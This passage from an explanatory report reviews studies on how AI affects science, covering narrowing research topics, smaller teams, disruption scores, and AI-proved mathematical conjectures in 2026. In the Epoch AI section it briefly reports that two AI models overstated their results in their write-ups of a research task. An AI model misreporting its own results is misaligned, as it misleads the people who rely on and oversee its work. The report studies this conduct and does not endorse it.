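The data fit this account but do not show researchers moving. The 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers in the same field, and fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers. They could cluster without narrowing the field as a whole. Papers that share any one technique may also be more alike than a random set of papers. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology to see whether AI's citation pattern was unusual, and the same comparison for breadth would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

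The narrowing could come from data rather than AI if AI users choose topics rich in data. The supplement gives this explanation some support. Topics whose papers mention data more often also use more AI, and the correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of early machine learning to 0.43 since 2023. Neither funding nor a topic's earlier citations showed such a relationship with AI use. But when Hao and colleagues sorted topics into ten tiers by how often their papers mention data, AI papers covered less ground than other papers in every tier. This weakens the data explanation but doesn't rule it out, because counting words such as "dataset" is a crude way to measure how much data a topic has.

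If data availability is the cause, narrowing is not inevitable. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist who studies science, told Zhao that the remedy is to build larger datasets in fields that have made little use of AI.

A narrower range of topics may also matter less than it sounds. Across 252 sub-fields, Hao and colleagues found almost no correlation between breadth of topics and average citations or disruption scores. They conclude that variety does no harm, but the same data also give no evidence that it helps, at least on these two measures.

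### Other studies of AI-assisted papers

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used a different method to detect AI use and a broader set of 227 million works that included the social sciences. They also found that AI-supported research was concentrated in a few topics. This research received more citations than other work, and journals in most fields retracted it more often.

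In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analysed over a million publications and reached a more favourable result. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they define as novelty combined with usefulness. They measure usefulness by citations, and AI papers are cited more in general, which may account for part of the difference.

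Scientists who applied existing AI models as tools did best at combining earlier knowledge in unusual ways, while those who adapted models to their own problem introduced more new phrases. This is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues report, because individual AI papers can combine unusual sources even if AI papers as a group concentrate on the same problems.

Most of these papers used older techniques such as image classifiers. The evidence on language models is thinner. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated their analysis on 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but they call this evidence preliminary. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models at first widened the range of topics in medicine and later narrowed it.

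That study also models what happens when many researchers rely on the same AI. In the model, each study's estimate is the truth plus a shared bias and its own random error. Averaging more studies reduces the random error but not the shared bias. The problem would be worse with copies of one AI model.

### Fewer people on each task

Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied how scientific teams divide their work, using 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025. The journal makes authors state their contributions under 14 standard headings, such as "conceptualization" and "software", which Bianchini and Coroama grouped into six tasks. For each task, they calculated the share of a paper's authors who took part and compared every year with 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They held team size, experience, field and international collaboration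 constant.

| Task | Change in the share of authors taking part, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing | 2.7 percentage points lower |
| Developing ideas and methods | 2.6 points lower |
| Coordination | 1.4 points lower |
| Carrying out the research | 0.9 points lower |
| Data and coding | About the same, after years of growth |

The changes are small. In a team of ten, a fall of 2.6 percentage points means one fewer person working on ideas in about every four papers. The fall is most striking in writing, where the share of authors taking part had been rising until 2022. Each author also took on slightly fewer kinds of task, and authors' tasks overlapped less. Bianchini and Coroama suggest that a researcher with a language model needs less help from colleagues on any one task and can hand work over more easily.

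The shift appeared in newly formed teams, which wrote nearly 90% of the papers. Teams whose exact members had published together before did not clearly depart from their earlier trends. These teams were far fewer, so a similar change would have been harder to detect, but the two groups also differed in models that compared them directly. Bianchini and Coroama think established teams have habits that are hard to change.

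This design cannot show that language models caused the shift. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so there is no unaffected comparison group, and the data don't record which authors used it. The years just before 2022 also included the pandemic, which disrupted collaboration and may have distorted the earlier trends. The contribution statements are self-reported and record whether someone took part, but not how much they did.

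### Whether AI-assisted small teams resemble earlier small teams

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI have smaller teams, averaging 5.57 authors compared with 6.90 for other papers. If smaller teams produce more disruptive work because they are small, AI papers should score slightly higher on the disruption index. On Leibel and Bornmann's average estimate, removing 1.33 authors would raise the score by about 0.012 standard deviations.

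The supplement reports lower disruption scores for AI papers, even though they have smaller teams and more citations. Disruption scores are hard to compare between groups of papers that differ in age and reference lists, and AI papers are mostly recent. Still, these results give no evidence that shrinking a team by adding AI makes its work more disruptive.

AI papers have fewer authors, and most of the missing ones are junior. These papers had 31% fewer authors who had never led a project, but only 11% fewer established ones. Kamal and Baten found that teams with more first-time authors scored higher on disruption, so AI-assisted teams may be losing the people who helped small teams score well. Participation in developing ideas has also fallen slightly, which would make teams more hierarchical, and Xu, Wu and Evans found less novel work in hierarchical teams.

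An AI-assisted team of three may do work that once took ten people, and so take on the large, well-defined projects that large teams used to do. But it has fewer people to coordinate and persuade, which is one proposed reason that small teams take risks. If Huang and Xie are right that larger teams are more disruptive, small teams had no advantage in disruption for an AI-assisted team to share.

### The open problems that AI solved in 2026

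Findings from papers that used image classifiers may not hold for the more capable AI systems of 2026. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which limited AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. In these models, scientists turn to more novel research only once AI passes a threshold of capability.

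Those systems have settled famous problems with very few people. In July, one mathematician, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

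The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones, was also proved in November. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits the company's own research system, which ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. In December, Anthropic released a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about whether certain transformations of infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of it in place. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the release credits an internal Claude model, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The audit reran the formal proof through three separate proof checkers, and it passed all three.

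The number of people involved is a poor measure of the effort behind such results. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude wrote 31 million tokens, roughly 20 million words, over two sessions.

### Solving recognised problems and posing new ones

People posed all of these problems, some of them long ago. Wu and colleagues argued that large teams tend to solve problems that a field already recognises. If so, these AI systems so far look more like large teams than small ones.

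Solving a known problem can require new ideas. On his theoretical computer science blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told him that it relies on a completely new and bizarre kind of code. Other researchers may find further uses for this code, in which case the proof would also have started a new line of research.

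AI has also overturned what experts expected. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and many researchers were confident that ω is 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's systems proved it is exactly 9/4. He had expected any proof that ω exceeds 2 to be about as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, by contrast, confirmed what he and most of his colleagues already believed (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*).

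The shortage of AI-posed problems may also come from how people use the systems. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed AI systems built for scientific discovery and found that in most of them people set the goal and check the result. Companies also have reason to choose famous problems, because a success is easy to recognise. Human breakthroughs also mostly answer known questions.

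In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

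This is only weak evidence that AI cannot invent. Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and most human attempts to improve training presumably fail. The relevant comparison is with skilled researchers given the same task and budget. The goal was also fixed in advance, so the test covers only finding a new answer to a given question.

AI agents have done no better at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. The test came from CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs, according to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

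One possible reason for the gap between mathematics and AI research is that a computer can check a proof, while judging a research paper takes experiments and taste.

### Why disruption scores have to wait

The disruption index cannot yet measure any of this work, because hardly any papers have had time to cite a proof from November 2026. Scores can take ten years to settle, so a reliable score may not exist before 2036.

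Even then, the scores may be hard to interpret. OpenAI and PSI posted their proofs on GitHub, and a citation database may not index them. Moshkovitz complained that the references in the Unique Games paper are often irrelevant, which could by itself make the proof look disruptive. AI systems may write many of the papers that cite these proofs, and nobody knows whether their citations will follow the habits the index depends on.
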